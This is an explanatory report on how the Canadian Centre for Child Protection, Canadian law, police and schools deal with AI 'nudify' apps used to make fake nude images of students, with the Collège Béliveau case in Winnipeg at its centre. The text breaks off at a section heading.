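# The Canadian Centre for Child Protection on nudify apps and deepfake nude images of students

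## The Centre, the apps and the reports it receives

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) is a national charity in Winnipeg that works to reduce the sexual abuse and exploitation of children. It runs Cybertip.ca, the national tipline for reporting such abuse when it happens online. In December 2023, fake nudes of girls at Collège Béliveau, a Winnipeg school, appeared online. Since then, C3P has commented on cases in which students use nudify apps on their classmates. A nudify app is an app, website or chatbot function that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. C3P has taken positions on the legal status of these images, how schools and parents should respond when a student makes one, and who should stop the tools.

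The charity works out of a brick building near the Assiniboine River. The building opened as an orphanage more than a century ago and later became a residential school for First Nations children, many of them hundreds of kilometres from their families, according to *Guardians on the prairies*, a Winnipeg Free Press profile (McLeod, 2026). Lianna McDonald is C3P's executive director. Jacques Marcoux, the director of research and analytics, often speaks for it on technology. Noni Classen spoke on schools as director of education, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection congratulates her on its *Press & Media* page on her appointment as Manitoba's Commissioner of Teacher Professional Conduct.

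Individuals, companies, foundations and governments fund C3P, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Social Value Report* (2024). The federal government has helped pay for the tipline for years. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists an agreement worth $15,285,000 for May 2019 to March 2024, or about $3.1 million a year. In December 2025 the government raised a later contribution from $18,185,000 to $19,185,000, and C3P announced further federal funding on November 5, 2026. The Government of Canada (2025) also spends over $27 million a year on a national strategy against online child sexual exploitation, in which C3P is a partner with the federal police (the RCMP) and Justice Canada. C3P names the telecommunications companies Bell, Telus and Shaw among its other supporters. The Centre therefore lobbies a government that helps pay for its tipline,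 and it compiles many of the statistics it uses in that lobbying. This is a good reason to check what each figure counts, but not a reason to disbelieve the figures.

Members of the public can report to Cybertip.ca anonymously. Staff sort the reports and send the relevant ones to police. By the end of 2025, the tipline had received more than 470,900 public reports and forwarded more than 38,400 to Canadian police or child welfare agencies, according to Cybertip.ca's *Our Results*. A second site, NeedHelpNow.ca, is for young people who fear that a nude of them from before they turned 18 is circulating. It lists steps they can take and people who can support them. Project Arachnid, the third service relevant to fake nudes, is software that searches the web for known abuse images and sends companies requests to remove them.

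### What a nudify app makes

A nudify app needs only one photo, which can come from a classmate's Instagram account. It keeps the face and generates a naked body, and the user needs no editing skill. Cabin Radio's *Experts say Canadian law governing AI deepfakes is lacking* reports that Shona Moreau, a McGill University law graduate, told a House of Commons committee in June 2024 that a single photo was now enough to make a lifelike fake of anyone. The result is a type of deepfake, C3P's term for videos, images or audio that look or sound completely realistic but that someone has altered using AI.

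A leaked nude is a real picture, often taken by the person in it, that somebody else passed on. A nudify app doesn't need a real nude, so a girl who has never undressed in front of a camera can find a fake nude of herself going round the school. The usual advice to teenagers not to send nudes would not have protected her.

A fake nude can still be serious for the victim even though the body isn't hers. Marcoux told Cabin Radio that the images "look very real" and that the victim must persuade friends, family and schoolmates that the picture is fake. The images also affect students who haven't been depicted yet. A mother in Yellowknife, where police charged two youths in 2026 with making such images, told the outlet that her daughter's friends were afraid to look at a certain classmate the wrong way in case photos of them turned up the next day. Almost every student has an ordinary photo online,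 so almost any of them can feel at risk.

### How Project Arachnid works

Arachnid is a crawler, a program that automatically visits web addresses and collects what it finds there. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* (2021), a report on the system's work from 2018 to 2020, the crawler starts from addresses reported by the public to Cybertip.ca, addresses submitted by participating companies, and parts of the web where child sexual abuse material (CSAM, meaning sexual images of people under 18) has appeared before. Those parts include the dark web, which people reach through special browsers that hide who they are.

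For every image or video it finds, Arachnid computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. It then looks for the same hash in a database of material that analysts or police have already verified. An exact hash matches only an identical file, so even the smallest edit prevents a match. Arachnid therefore also uses perceptual hashing, which still matches files after minor modifications, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*.

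When the hashes match, Arachnid automatically sends a removal notice to whichever company has the most immediate control over the file. When they don't match but the file comes from a site that hosts known CSAM, it goes into a queue for a trained analyst. The analyst classifies it as CSAM, "harmful-abusive" (C3P's label for images that may not be criminal but still harm the child), or neither. If the analyst confirms it, its hash goes into the database so that later copies match automatically. After sending a notice, the crawler returns to the address every 24 hours and sends another each time the file is still there.

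Because of those repeats, the number of notices is much larger than the number of images. Between 2018 and 2020, Arachnid sent 3.8 million notices about 626,110 items, roughly six for each. The more recent totals also count notices rather than images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Eight years of Project Arachnid* (2025) gives a total of 47 million, and the total was more than 141 million by July 1, 2026.

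C3P cannot delete anything from someone else's server, so what happens after a notice is up to the company. In CTV News' *These trends are making the spread of child sex abuse worse* (2025), Marcoux estimated that companies remove the content within about 48 hours in about 70% of cases, which he called "not fast enough". In the other 30%, they take longer or do not remove it at all. The 2021 report gave a median removal time of under 24 hours, but one item in ten stayed up for more than 42 days (the report also calls this "seven weeks", which would be 49). Of the items that drew a notice, 48% were files that C3P had already flagged to the same provider, so companies were often taking down a picture and then allowing it to be uploaded again.

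These rates cover only files that Arachnid found and C3P confirmed, so they don't measure the overall chance of getting a fake nude of a student off the internet. A nudified picture of a high school student is unusually hard for the system to find and confirm. A less important limitation is that C3P counts a file as removed when the crawler can no longer find it at its old address, and a file can disappear for reasons unrelated to the notice.

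A new AI-generated nude is hard to find because no fingerprint in the database can match it, Marcoux explained in Future of Good's *Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns of “growing wave”*. The crawler also cannot tell an AI image from a real one. A person has to review each suspect picture, and the queue is long. In 2021 analysts had yet to look at 32.9 million of the 37.9 million suspect files that Arachnid had collected, or 87%. By July 2026 the system had sent more than 126 million files for review since its launch, to a network that now has 76 analysts in 17 countries. The 2021 report drew its suspect files only from sites that host known CSAM, so a fake nude on a site with no history of it might not enter the queue unless somebody reported it.

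Age is the other difficulty, because an analyst can recognize a young child but cannot reliably tell a physically mature 16-year-old from an adult without knowing who she is. C3P found that images of older adolescents took much longer to come down than images of younger children, and it says people are more likely to upload teenagers' images again. The databases also cover teenagers less well. A 2018 report by Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT described an international "baseline" for the worst material. Among other things, the image must show a real child and not be artificially created, and the child must not have passed the first signs of puberty. A nudified photo of a 15-year-old would normally fail the puberty test and probably the other one too. C3P's own categories are wider, but Arachnid also relies on hashes from other organizations.

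Arachnid has little access to the places where students pass pictures around. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid Privacy Policy* states that it collects only "public-facing content", and the 2021 report describes social media and direct messaging platforms as largely inaccessible to it. For closed groups on services such as Facebook or WhatsApp, C3P depends on tips. The crawler cannot find an image that stays in a group chat or on a phone. This is a serious gap, because Cybertip.ca has warned that private messaging is a key channel for online sexual violence against teenagers.

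C3P narrows the gap a little in two ways. It offers companies a free tool, Shield, that checks uploads against Arachnid's fingerprints, so a platform that adopts it can block a known picture in places the crawler can't visit. A young person can also ask C3P to have Arachnid look for her images and send notices on her behalf. Both depend on someone already having the picture or its fingerprint. Arachnid can be a real help to a student whose fake nude has moved from a chat to a public website. Until then, her best chance is that someone who has received the picture tells an adult.

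### What the counts count

Cybertip.ca publishes yearly totals of reports from the public. In 2026, when the Canadian Centre for Child Protection released an updated guide for schools, it also published figures on the non-consensual distribution of intimate images (NCDII), or sharing a sexual image of someone without their consent. The table shows figures from this release alongside those from Cybertip.ca's *Reports From the Public Processed in 2024* and *Reports from the public in 2025*. The percentages are shares of the NCDII reports from young people.

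| What C3P counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from the public | 29,505 | 28,116 |
| Reports of CSAM online | 22,950 | 17,342 |
| Web addresses in those CSAM reports | 197,404 | about 200,338 |
| NCDII reports from young people in Canada | 436 | 527 |
| NCDII reports from young people that involved AI | 7 (1.6%) | 19 (3.6%) |

The AI share more than doubled, but the increase was only 12 reports, which one incident at one school could produce if each of the girls affected reported it. The figures are consistent with a growing problem but too small to show how fast it is growing. In both years more than 96% of these reports did not involve AI, so the tipline's typical case still involves a real picture.

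The tipline's table for 2024 lists 271 NCDII reports in total, fewer than the 436 that C3P later said had come from children alone. C3P does not explain the difference in either place. A likely reason is that staff filed some reports about teenagers' shared nudes under CSAM instead. The categories in the table add up exactly to the total number of reports, so staff must have filed each report under only one. In 2025 C3P changed its categories and let one report count under several, so the fall in CSAM reports from 2024 to 2025 is not evidence that CSAM declined.

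CTV News reported in 2025 that C3P was getting hundreds of calls a week from young people who needed help removing content. Even 200 a week would come to more than 10,000 a year, about twenty times the 527 reports counted under the NCDII heading. That count evidently leaves out most of the calls, some of which concern sextortion (blackmail with a sexual image).

In *Police and child protection agency say parents need to know*, a 2024 release with the Ontario Provincial Police, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said Cybertip.ca had handled "close to 4,000" sexual deepfake images and videos of minors over the previous twelve months. This number is much larger than the 7 AI reports in 2024 partly because it counts files rather than reports. A single report can contain many web addresses (the average CSAM report in 2024 had between eight and nine), and a single address can hold many pictures.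 The 7 reports also came only from young people in Canada about the sharing of intimate images, while the 4,000 files were not limited in this way. Nearly 13,000 of the tipline's reports in 2024 came from outside the country.

The number of files per victim or offender also varies. Cabin Radio cites a Quebec man sentenced in 2023 for making more than 86,000 deepfake videos and photos that met the legal definition of CSAM. That is more than twenty times C3P's figure of 4,000 for a year. The 4,000 shows that the tipline was receiving this material in quantity by 2024, but not how many students had made it or appeared in it.

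None of these numbers measures prevalence, the share of young people to whom this has happened. Measuring that would require a survey of a representative sample of teenagers. Tipline reports come only from people who know that an image exists, have heard of the tipline and decide to write in. C3P's analysts say that teenage victims often want to avoid a police response and further attention. But several people may also report the same incident, and a publicity campaign can increase the number of reports even if what students are doing has not changed.

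In the Yellowknife case, the students took their concerns to the school, which one mother said dismissed them, and parents then went to the police. Neither step would add to Cybertip.ca's count. The RCMP in the Northwest Territories told Cabin Radio that there were 36 occurrences of this type of offence in 2025, committed by youths and adults. In 2024, Cybertip.ca received 20 reports of all types from the three northern territories combined.

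## Is a fake nude of a student child sexual abuse material? The Collège Béliveau case

Late on Monday, December 11, 2023, students at Collège Béliveau told staff that fake nudes of girls at the school were circulating online. The school, in Winnipeg's Windsor Park neighbourhood, has just under 600 students in grades 7 to 12. School officials contacted the police and Cybertip.ca, and on Thursday afternoon they emailed parents, according to CBC News' *AI-generated fake nude photos of girls from Winnipeg school posted online* (2023). The officials wrote that the original photos seemed to come from publicly accessible social media. They promised to contact the caregivers of every student whose altered picture they had, but warned that they might not have them all.

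In CTV News' *Winnipeg high school reports 'explicitly altered' photos of students shared online*, a spokesperson for the Louis Riel School Division, which runs the school, said students had used AI to make the images and the division could confirm 17 of them. People said there were more, so 17 is a minimum. The school never said how many girls the images showed. By February 2024 the division would not discuss the number of photos or victims, or whether it had identified who made the images.

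The school arranged to upload the images it received to Project Arachnid. Stephen Sauer, the director of Cybertip.ca, told CBC News that he knew of no earlier Canadian case in which teenagers at a school had done this to other teenagers. The police counter-exploitation unit investigated for about two months and closed the case without charges. Constable Dani McKinnon wrote that, as the police understood it, "all involved parties were satisfied with this final decision", according to CBC News' *No criminal charges laid after AI-generated fake nudes of girls from Winnipeg* (2024). One girl's mother told CBC News that she was disappointed.

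When the investigation began, Lloyd Richardson, C3P's information technology director, categorized the images as child sexual abuse material, the Winnipeg Free Press reported. He thought that many perpetrators do not "understand the gravity of what they're doing". That week, Sauer told CBC that an image made as a joke "can still be considered" child sexual abuse material under the law. He told CTV more bluntly that, real or digital, "it is child sexual abuse material". His statement to CBC is easier to defend, because the answer depends partly on what a particular picture shows. C3P's staff can classify an image to get it removed, but only a court can decide that making it was a crime.

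### The child abuse material offence

Section 163.1 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to make, distribute, possess or access what the Code called "child pornography" until October 2025 and now calls "child sexual abuse and exploitation material". The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015), in the version that applied in December 2023, covered a picture if it showed someone who was, or was depicted as, under 18 in explicit sexual activity. It also covered a picture if its "dominant characteristic" was that it showed the sexual organs or anal region of someone under 18 for a sexual purpose. Both rules applied whether or not the picture was made by electronic or mechanical means.

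A typical fake nude of a 15-year-old shows her standing naked, not engaged in sexual activity, so the relevant part of the definition is the part about nudity. She is a real person under 18, and the app's whole purpose is to show her without clothes. The defence that the body is not hers looks weak, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) that the offence covers imaginary people as well as real ones. An offence that covers a wholly invented child would seem to cover a real girl's face on an invented body too.

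Two other points are more open to argument. A student might say the picture was a joke with no sexual purpose, although Sauer thought a joke could still qualify. And in 2023 the section did not define "sexual organ", so a lawyer could have argued that it didn't cover a picture showing only breasts. Parliament settled that in 2026 with a definition that includes "breasts that are or appear to be female breasts". The White Hatter, an online-safety education group, still cautioned in its September 2026 post *Canada Has Made Intimate Deepfakes Illegal* against assuming that every sexualized AI image of a minor meets every element of the offence. The caution is right, but a realistic, fully naked picture of a known 15-year-old is about as clear a case as an AI image could be.

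The offence doesn't depend on whether the girl consented, whether the picture looks real or whether the maker showed it to anybody. For adults, the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), as currently worded, sets a maximum of 14 years in prison for making or distributing the material and 10 years for possessing it, with minimum sentences of six months to a year. Courts sentence people aged 12 to 17 under the Youth Criminal Justice Act.

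In *Sharpe*, the court made a narrow exception for material that the accused created alone, held alone and kept exclusively for personal use, as York University's *The Sharpe decision on possession and distribution of child pornography* explains. A student who made a fake nude and never showed it to anyone might try to rely on this exception, but it is at least debatable whether someone who uploads a classmate's photo to an app has created the result "alone". The exception could not have helped anyone who shared the Béliveau images.

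A Canadian court had already applied the offence to deepfakes of children. In April 2023, eight months before the Béliveau images appeared, a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche, the man with the 86,000 files, to more than three years in prison. Larouche pleaded guilty to making at least seven deepfake videos, according to National Post's *Canadians have very limited options* (2024). However, a guilty plea is weaker authority than a ruling after a contested trial, and Larouche was a 61-year-old man, not a high school student.

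### The intimate image offence

Section 162.1, which dates from 2015, prohibits sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent. The prosecution must prove that the accused knew the person in the image did not consent, or was reckless about whether they did. Unlike section 163.1, it applies to images of people of any age and does not cover making or possessing an image.

Until 2026, an intimate image had to be a recording of a person who was nude, exposing sexual parts of the body or engaged in sexual activity. The person also had to have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, both at the time of the recording and when the accused shared it. A nudified photo doesn't fit this definition well, because nobody recorded the girl naked and the original photo may have been on a public Instagram account.

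Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University who studies sexual violence involving technology, thought in 2024 that a prosecutor could still argue that the intimate image offence covered deepfakes. Courts later rejected that argument. In a 2025 Ontario case described by Cabin Radio, a man had shared a picture of his wife's head on another woman's naked body. Justice Brian Puddington found the photographs deplorable but refused to "shoehorn images into a definition". The intimate image offence therefore did not cover a fake nude of an adult, and the child sexual abuse material offence covered one only if it depicted her as a minor.

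Parliament closed most of this gap with Bill C-16, which was introduced in December 2025 and received royal assent on June 18, 2026, as chapter 19 of that year's statutes. Most of it came into force on July 18, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) adds a second kind of intimate image: a visual representation, including one made with AI, that shows an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The fake must be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". The new definition does not require proof of an expectation of privacy in the original photo. The Act also makes it a crime to threaten to share such an image and raises the maximum penalty for sharing from five years to ten.

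The table applies both offences to fake nudes, on the assumption that the picture of the 15-year-old meets the definition in section 163.1.

| Conduct | December 2023 | Since July 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake nude of a 15-year-old and keeping it | Section 163.1, subject to the *Sharpe* exception | Section 163.1, subject to the *Sharpe* exception |
| Sharing a fake nude of a 15-year-old | Section 163.1 | Section 163.1, and section 162.1 if the fake is convincing |
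| Making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it | Neither | Neither |
| Sharing a fake nude of an adult | Neither, as courts have read the old law | Section 162.1 if the fake is convincing |

Some high school students turn 18 during grade 12 and are then legally adults. In 2023, sharing a fake nude of a 17-year-old girl could be a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but sharing one made from a photo taken after she turned 18 might not have broken either section.

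### Why police laid no charges

McKinnon gave only reasons that apply "generally speaking": problems with evidence, what the victims want, the likelihood of conviction, and the nuances of AI-related crimes and the law. She did not say which had mattered at Collège Béliveau. CTV News' *No charges laid over explicit, AI-generated photos of Winnipeg students* (2024) reports the same list.

Many people blamed a gap in the law. David Gerhard, the head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, said in that CTV report that broadly "it's not illegal to generate an image and then share that". This was roughly true of pictures of adults, but wrong, or at best incomplete, for pictures of students under 18. Dunn also told CBC News that the case exposed a gap, since legislators had written many of the early intimate image laws before deepfakes were widely known. According to CBC, she added that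 the laws used against Larouche did not quite cover the Winnipeg incident.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the wording of section 163.1. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Harms Caused by Illegal, Sexually Explicit Material online*, based on June 2024 hearings, noted that the intimate image provisions might not cover deepfakes unless the person shown is, or appears to be, under 18. Section 162.1 has no exception for age, so the committee was presumably thinking of section 163.1. Either way, the gap it described concerned adults.

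The gap in the law might still have influenced the police. During the investigation, McKinnon told a Winnipeg radio station that there was a gap between what the law says and how the technology works. A police spokesperson described the file to CTV News as a report of the distribution of intimate images, the offence that did not cover fakes. Investigators who looked only at that offence could have concluded that they had no case. But nothing on the public record shows that this happened, and a counter-exploitation unit would presumably know the child abuse material offence well.

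Dunn's other explanation, which does not depend on a gap in the law, was that police have discretion over whether to charge young people. She noted that the people responsible might be minors, and the Winnipeg Free Press later reported that the accused were teenage boys. Dunn also raised the possibility that the victims had not cooperated, but thought this would not necessarily prevent a case with digital evidence from going ahead. Discretion seems the most likely of these explanations because it fits the suspects' ages and the police's remark that everyone involved was satisfied, but the police have never confirmed it.

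### What Manitoba and the school division did next

On March 14, 2024, a month after the investigation closed, the province introduced a bill to extend its civil law on intimate images to cover fakes. Signy Arnason, C3P's associate executive director, supported the bill in a Manitoba government release (2024). She pointed to "the ever-growing number of nude generator apps" and said C3P was dealing with the problem "on the front lines" with young people.

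The bill became law on June 4, 2024, and took effect the same day. The Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *The Intimate Image Protection Amendment Act (Distribution of Fake Intimate Images)* (2024) defines a fake intimate image as one that falsely depicts an identifiable person as nude, or in explicit sexual activity, "in a reasonably convincing manner". It must also be reasonable to suspect that the person would not consent to its creation or distribution. The person depicted can sue whoever distributed the image, whether or not the police lay charges. However, the amendment has no clause extending it to images shared before it took effect, so it offered no obvious remedy to the girls at Collège Béliveau.

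Manitoba was catching up with British Columbia, Saskatchewan, New Brunswick and Prince Edward Island, whose laws already mentioned altered images. British Columbia's law lets people go to a tribunal instead of a court, where suing is slow and expensive for a teenager who mainly wants to get a picture off her classmates' phones. The tribunal can penalize websites up to $5,000 a day for ignoring a removal order. In November 2025 Manitoba proposed further changes that would cover "nearly nude" images and threats to distribute an image (Davidson, 2025, *Manitoba introduces intimate images legislation with ‘nearly nude’ addition*).

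The school division announced plans to give students lessons on consent and responsible internet use, and may have given them. Then, on January 15, 2025, chief superintendent Christian Michalik sent employees a protocol for what to do if they receive an unsolicited intimate image. According to the Winnipeg Free Press, the recipient must write down when it arrived, who sent it and how, describe the content, and tell a supervisor or principal. The instruction "Never forward the image" was in bold.

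Michalik cited section 162.1 as the reason. Katie Szilagyi, a law professor at the University of Manitoba, welcomed the protocol but called the rule "a particularly hard line", since that section exempts sharing that serves the public good. For a fake nude of a student, section 163.1 was the more relevant offence in January 2025. It has its own defence for acts with a legitimate purpose connected with justice or education, among other things, if they do not create an undue risk to young people. A teacher who forwards a picture to the principal might well be protected. But every forwarded copy is another file that someone can leak, so the rule makes sense even if no prosecutor would charge the teacher.

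### Charges against students in Alberta

Police elsewhere have laid child sexual abuse material charges over such images, though Winnipeg police did not. In December 2025, Alberta's Internet Child Exploitation unit charged a 17-year-old Calgary boy with offences including making and distributing child sexual abuse and exploitation material. Police allege that he used AI to sexualize photos of girls from several high schools and shared the results on social media, CP24 reported.

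On June 1, 2026, the same unit charged two 14-year-old boys at an Edmonton junior high school with voyeurism and with making and possessing child sexual exploitation material, according to *Students charged after using AI to sexual classmates* (2026), a release from ALERT, the Alberta police organization that includes the unit. It alleges that the boys took pictures of girls without their consent, took others from the girls' social media accounts and sexualized them with AI. A teacher had gone to the police in late March after students complained. The two youths in Yellowknife also face charges of making, transmitting and possessing abuse material, although the police allege only that they shared the pictures with each other.

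These charges support C3P's reading of the law. All of them predate the federal deepfake offence, so police evidently thought that section 163.1 already covered what the students had allegedly done. But charges are only allegations, and no court has yet ruled on the definition in a reported judgment in any of these cases. Police practice also varies, and police in Guelph, Ontario, laid no charges in a similar case. Staff Sergeant Mark Auger of the Alberta unit told The Canadian Press that an image becomes a matter for charges "when it's weaponized and used to hurt another person". Auger was describing how police use their discretion, since section 163.1 contains no such condition.

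Some scholars accept that the offence applies but object to using it on teenagers. Lara Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University, told CP24 that deepfakes, though non-consensual, are "not the same thing" as a recording of an actual sexual violation. A conviction can put a young person on the sex offender registry and lead to an order to provide DNA, which she considers too blunt a response. Dunn, who has similar misgivings, told Cabin Radio in 2026 that a charge for creating or distributing an intimate image would suit these cases better, but that the law did not then allow it.

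Karaian had suggested using the 2015 intimate image offence, as courts can when teenagers pass on real nudes. Since July 18, 2026, that offence has also covered convincing fakes. Police and prosecutors can now use it instead of section 163.1, though they don't have to, and it has a lower maximum penalty and no minimum sentence. Éducaloi, a Quebec legal information group, still warns that someone who shares an intimate image of a minor can also face the child abuse material charge. Richardson's remark about gravity can support either side. If teenagers don't understand how serious the act is, they would learn it from a serious charge, but their ignorance is also a reason to doubt that they deserve the label.

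### C3P's case for criminalizing creation

Monique St. Germain, C3P's general counsel, appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights on April 15, 2026, as it studied Bill C-16. She welcomed the bill's deepfake provision and new offences for threats, but wanted the law to cover making a sexual deepfake as well as sharing it. "It's the creation that starts the chain of victimization," she told the committee (*Evidence*, 2026).

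She supported this by noting that Cybertip.ca had handled 9,000 AI-generated sexual images and videos of minors in 2024. The number shows why C3P is worried, but it is poor evidence for this amendment because making such an image of a child was already a crime under section 163.1. The change St. Germain wanted would mainly protect adults, including students who have turned 18.

Anthony Housefather, a committee member, asked what harm a deepfake does if nobody shares it. St. Germain answered that it can reinforce the maker's distorted beliefs about the woman in it, and that a collection of such pictures can make him feel women are available to him. She also thought the existence of the images harms women and girls generally. These harms are harder to demonstrate than humiliation in front of a whole school. A stronger argument is that a saved picture can be shared in seconds, and by the time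 the law applies, the victim has lost control of it. St. Germain acknowledged that an offence of creating deepfakes might need more study to comply with the constitution, but believed it was possible.

Kristin Szabo of Daughter Project Canada, a group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children, objected at the same meeting to the requirement that a fake be likely to pass for a real recording. She argued that the harm does not depend on how convincing the picture is, and proposed covering any image "presented or capable of being presented" as real. The realism requirement keeps cartoons and crude collages out of the offence, which matters because a ban on sharing images restricts freedom of expression. The dispute matters less for students under 18 because section 163.1 does not require realism.

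Parliament kept the realism requirement and did not add an offence for creating a fake nude. So a student can still make a convincing fake nude of an 18-year-old classmate and keep it on a phone without committing either offence, but threatening to send it to someone is now a crime.

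## What the Centre tells schools and parents to do

C3P's main advice for schools is in *Youth NCDII*, a free guide released in February 2026. It covers what staff should do when students share sexual images of each other without consent, including AI fakes. C3P describes it as an update of its guide on "self/peer exploitation", its earlier term for what the media called sexting. C3P wrote the earlier guide with advice from educators, police officers, Crown prosecutors, child development experts and psychologists, according to its *Assisting Schools in Responding to the Impact of Sexting Incidents on Youth*. Justice Canada and Bell supported it.

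The old name implied that a teenager who sent a nude of herself was part of the problem, and so did some of the advice. In *A Resource Guide for Families* (2017), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) suggested that parents take away the affected child's phone, partly "as a consequence for her/his error in judgment". C3P still suggests limiting the child's phone use, but now wants parents to explain that this is for her safety and isn't a punishment. The change suits deepfakes, which don't require a nude from the victim. Elsewhere, the new guide is still worded as if the picture were real.

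C3P uses "affected youth" for the young person in the image and "acting-out youth" for a student who has shared it or has a copy. The second definition doesn't explicitly include making an image, though anyone who makes a fake will normally have a copy.

### Three dimensions, four steps and two branches

C3P asks schools to consider three dimensions of an incident: nature, intent and extent. Nature is how sexually explicit the image is, from a student in underwear to an identifiable student in a sexual act. Intent is whether the student responsible acted impulsively or maliciously, and extent is how far the image has spread. The flow chart at the back of the guide also refers to three dimensions but lists four, adding the impact on the affected youth. This addition is sensible because an image that only a few people have seen can still make a girl afraid to come to school.

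Staff then take four steps:

1. They speak with the affected youth. They tell her that she isn't in trouble and explain what they will do next, including whom they may have to notify. C3P cautions against promises they may not be able to keep.
2. They assess the incident. They ask what worries her most and what she would like to happen, then who made the image, when, and how it spread. They listen for signs of coercion or an adult's involvement.
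3. They gather and verify information. If necessary, they talk to other students one at a time and ask them not to discuss it with friends.
4. They speak with the acting-out youth, tell him why he is there and ask for his account. They can consider confiscating phones for a while if school policy allows it, but C3P recommends against looking through them.

Throughout, staff should avoid viewing the image if they can, and they should not copy it. A description is usually enough. This keeps more adults from seeing the girl's picture and keeps staff from possessing material that may be illegal. C3P also tells schools not to suspend the affected youth. A suspension would take her out of class for something another student did, even if the principal saw it as a way to protect her. C3P wants staff to treat a student who forwarded images as someone who made a mistake and has to make amends, not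 "like an offender."

After the fourth step, the school decides whether the incident was impulsive or malicious. If it was impulsive, staff phone the parents, arrange a private meeting, share only confirmed facts and ask that all sexual images be deleted from devices and accounts. They also arrange support and watch for bullying. The instructions are confusing about which parents to call, though both families need a call. They begin with the parents of the affected youth, but the talking points include confirming whether "their child has a copy or has shared" the image, which fits the parents of the other students.

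The guide is inconsistent about whether schools should report malicious incidents to the police. Its list of dos and don'ts tells schools to report malicious behaviour, but its instructions for handling malicious incidents leave that decision to the school. If the police decline to act, staff return to the steps for impulsive incidents.

### A fake nude sent to four friends

Suppose a 15-year-old boy copies a classmate's photo from Instagram, makes a fake nude of her and sends it to four friends. One of the friends tells a teacher the next morning, and the boy says it was a joke.

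Nature and extent are fairly easy to judge. The picture shows full nudity, the third of four points on C3P's scale, and it has been on at least five phones. The teacher doesn't ask to see it. A vice-principal speaks first to the girl, who may not have known the picture existed, then to each friend separately to find out whether he passed it on, and finally to the boy.

His intent is much harder to judge. C3P warns staff not to make assumptions about it, and contrasts a student who is "upset and impulsive" with one who is "angry with the intent to hurt". This boy may be neither. Choosing a photo, uploading it and picking four people to send the result to is more deliberate than forwarding a picture in a temper, but he may not have wanted to hurt the girl, or may not have thought about her feelings.

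The flow chart gives different signs of malice: a power imbalance, or conduct that is coercive, "surreptitious, and/or deceptive". The boy didn't tell the girl what he was doing, so he acted surreptitiously. A realistic fake is arguably deceptive too, although his friends may have known it was fake. Read literally, the chart would classify almost every secretly made deepfake as malicious, even one that a 12-year-old made on a dare. Secrecy can help identify malice when the picture is real, because some students pose for a picture and others don't know they are being recorded. It helps much less with nudify apps, because hardly anyone who uses one asks the victim first.

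Staff would learn more from facts that differ between cases, such as whether the boy threatened the girl, told people the picture was real, had made others, or kept sharing it after someone objected. By these criteria, sending a single picture as a joke might be judged impulsive, while making a folder of fakes of nine girls would not. But staff who don't look through the boy's phone may never learn about the folder.

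C3P's template letter doesn't fit this case either. The girl's parents can send it to the families of students who may have the image. It says the image "was taken in circumstances considered to be private and personal", wording that C3P also used in 2017. That fits a leaked selfie, but in this example someone used AI to make the nude from a photo on Instagram. The parents should instead write that the image is a fake, made with AI without their daughter's consent. The guide's summary of the intimate image offence doesn't fit either, because C3P wrote it before the offence covered convincing fakes.

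### Deleting the picture and keeping the evidence

The template letter also asks the other family to delete every copy immediately and to confirm within two to seven days that they have done so. It presents the request as a way to avoid involving the police. C3P makes an exception to deletion when the police are already investigating, and says families should then follow police directions about evidence.

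Deleting the picture quickly prevents those copies from being forwarded, and C3P has found that getting it down is the affected youth's main concern. But the exception helps only if an investigation has already begun. In the example, the school might decide on Tuesday that the boy acted impulsively, and the families might clear all five phones that evening. If a second girl comes forward on Friday, the police could start without the pictures or the accompanying messages. Parents may also go to the police after the school has finished, as parents in Yellowknife did. Investigators can sometimes recover deleted files, but a school shouldn't rely on that.

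In 2017 C3P told parents to save texts, images and videos if there had been threats or coercion. It has dropped that advice, perhaps because a parent who saves a nude of a child is keeping illegal material. C3P could have replaced it with advice on what parents can safely record.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, gives schools more detail. Its *Guide to responding to image-based abuse, including sexual extortion* (2026) tells staff not to copy, print, delete or share the material. They should write down what it is, where it appeared and which accounts posted it, and secure the device if school policy allows. If the police are coming, staff should ask the student not to touch the device and, where possible, staff should watch it with a witness present. eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026) says to report to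 the police first, then to eSafety.

| Question | C3P | eSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Should staff view the image? | Not if they can avoid it | Not if they can avoid it |
| Should they copy it? | No | No |
| Should anyone delete it? | Yes, unless police are investigating | No, leave that to police |
| Why take the phones? | To stop further sharing | To preserve evidence |
| Who questions the student responsible? | School staff ask for his account | Police conduct any formal interview |
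| When should the school contact police? | When the behaviour seems malicious, an adult is involved or the content depicts a crime | At the start of the reporting process |

The Australian approach preserves evidence, and a vice-principal doesn't have to decide what a 15-year-old intended before calling the police. But the picture stays on the locked-away phone, and the girl may want it deleted that day. Australian schools also have a regulator with legal powers to help remove intimate images, whereas C3P can only ask companies to remove them.

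Schools there don't always follow the advice. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said reporting to police was "not always happening", according to Education Matters' *When seeing isn't believing*. eSafety says she has written to education ministers urging them to make sure schools meet their mandatory reporting obligations.

A Canadian school could avoid much of the problem by asking the police or Cybertip.ca for advice before it asks anyone to delete anything. C3P already recommends that staff who think the conduct may warrant police involvement report it before they speak to the acting-out youth. Some provinces also require people to report child sexual abuse material, and C3P tells schools there to consult a lawyer. A school in one of those provinces may have to report the picture regardless of what it thinks the boy intended.

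### Making amends, school discipline or charges

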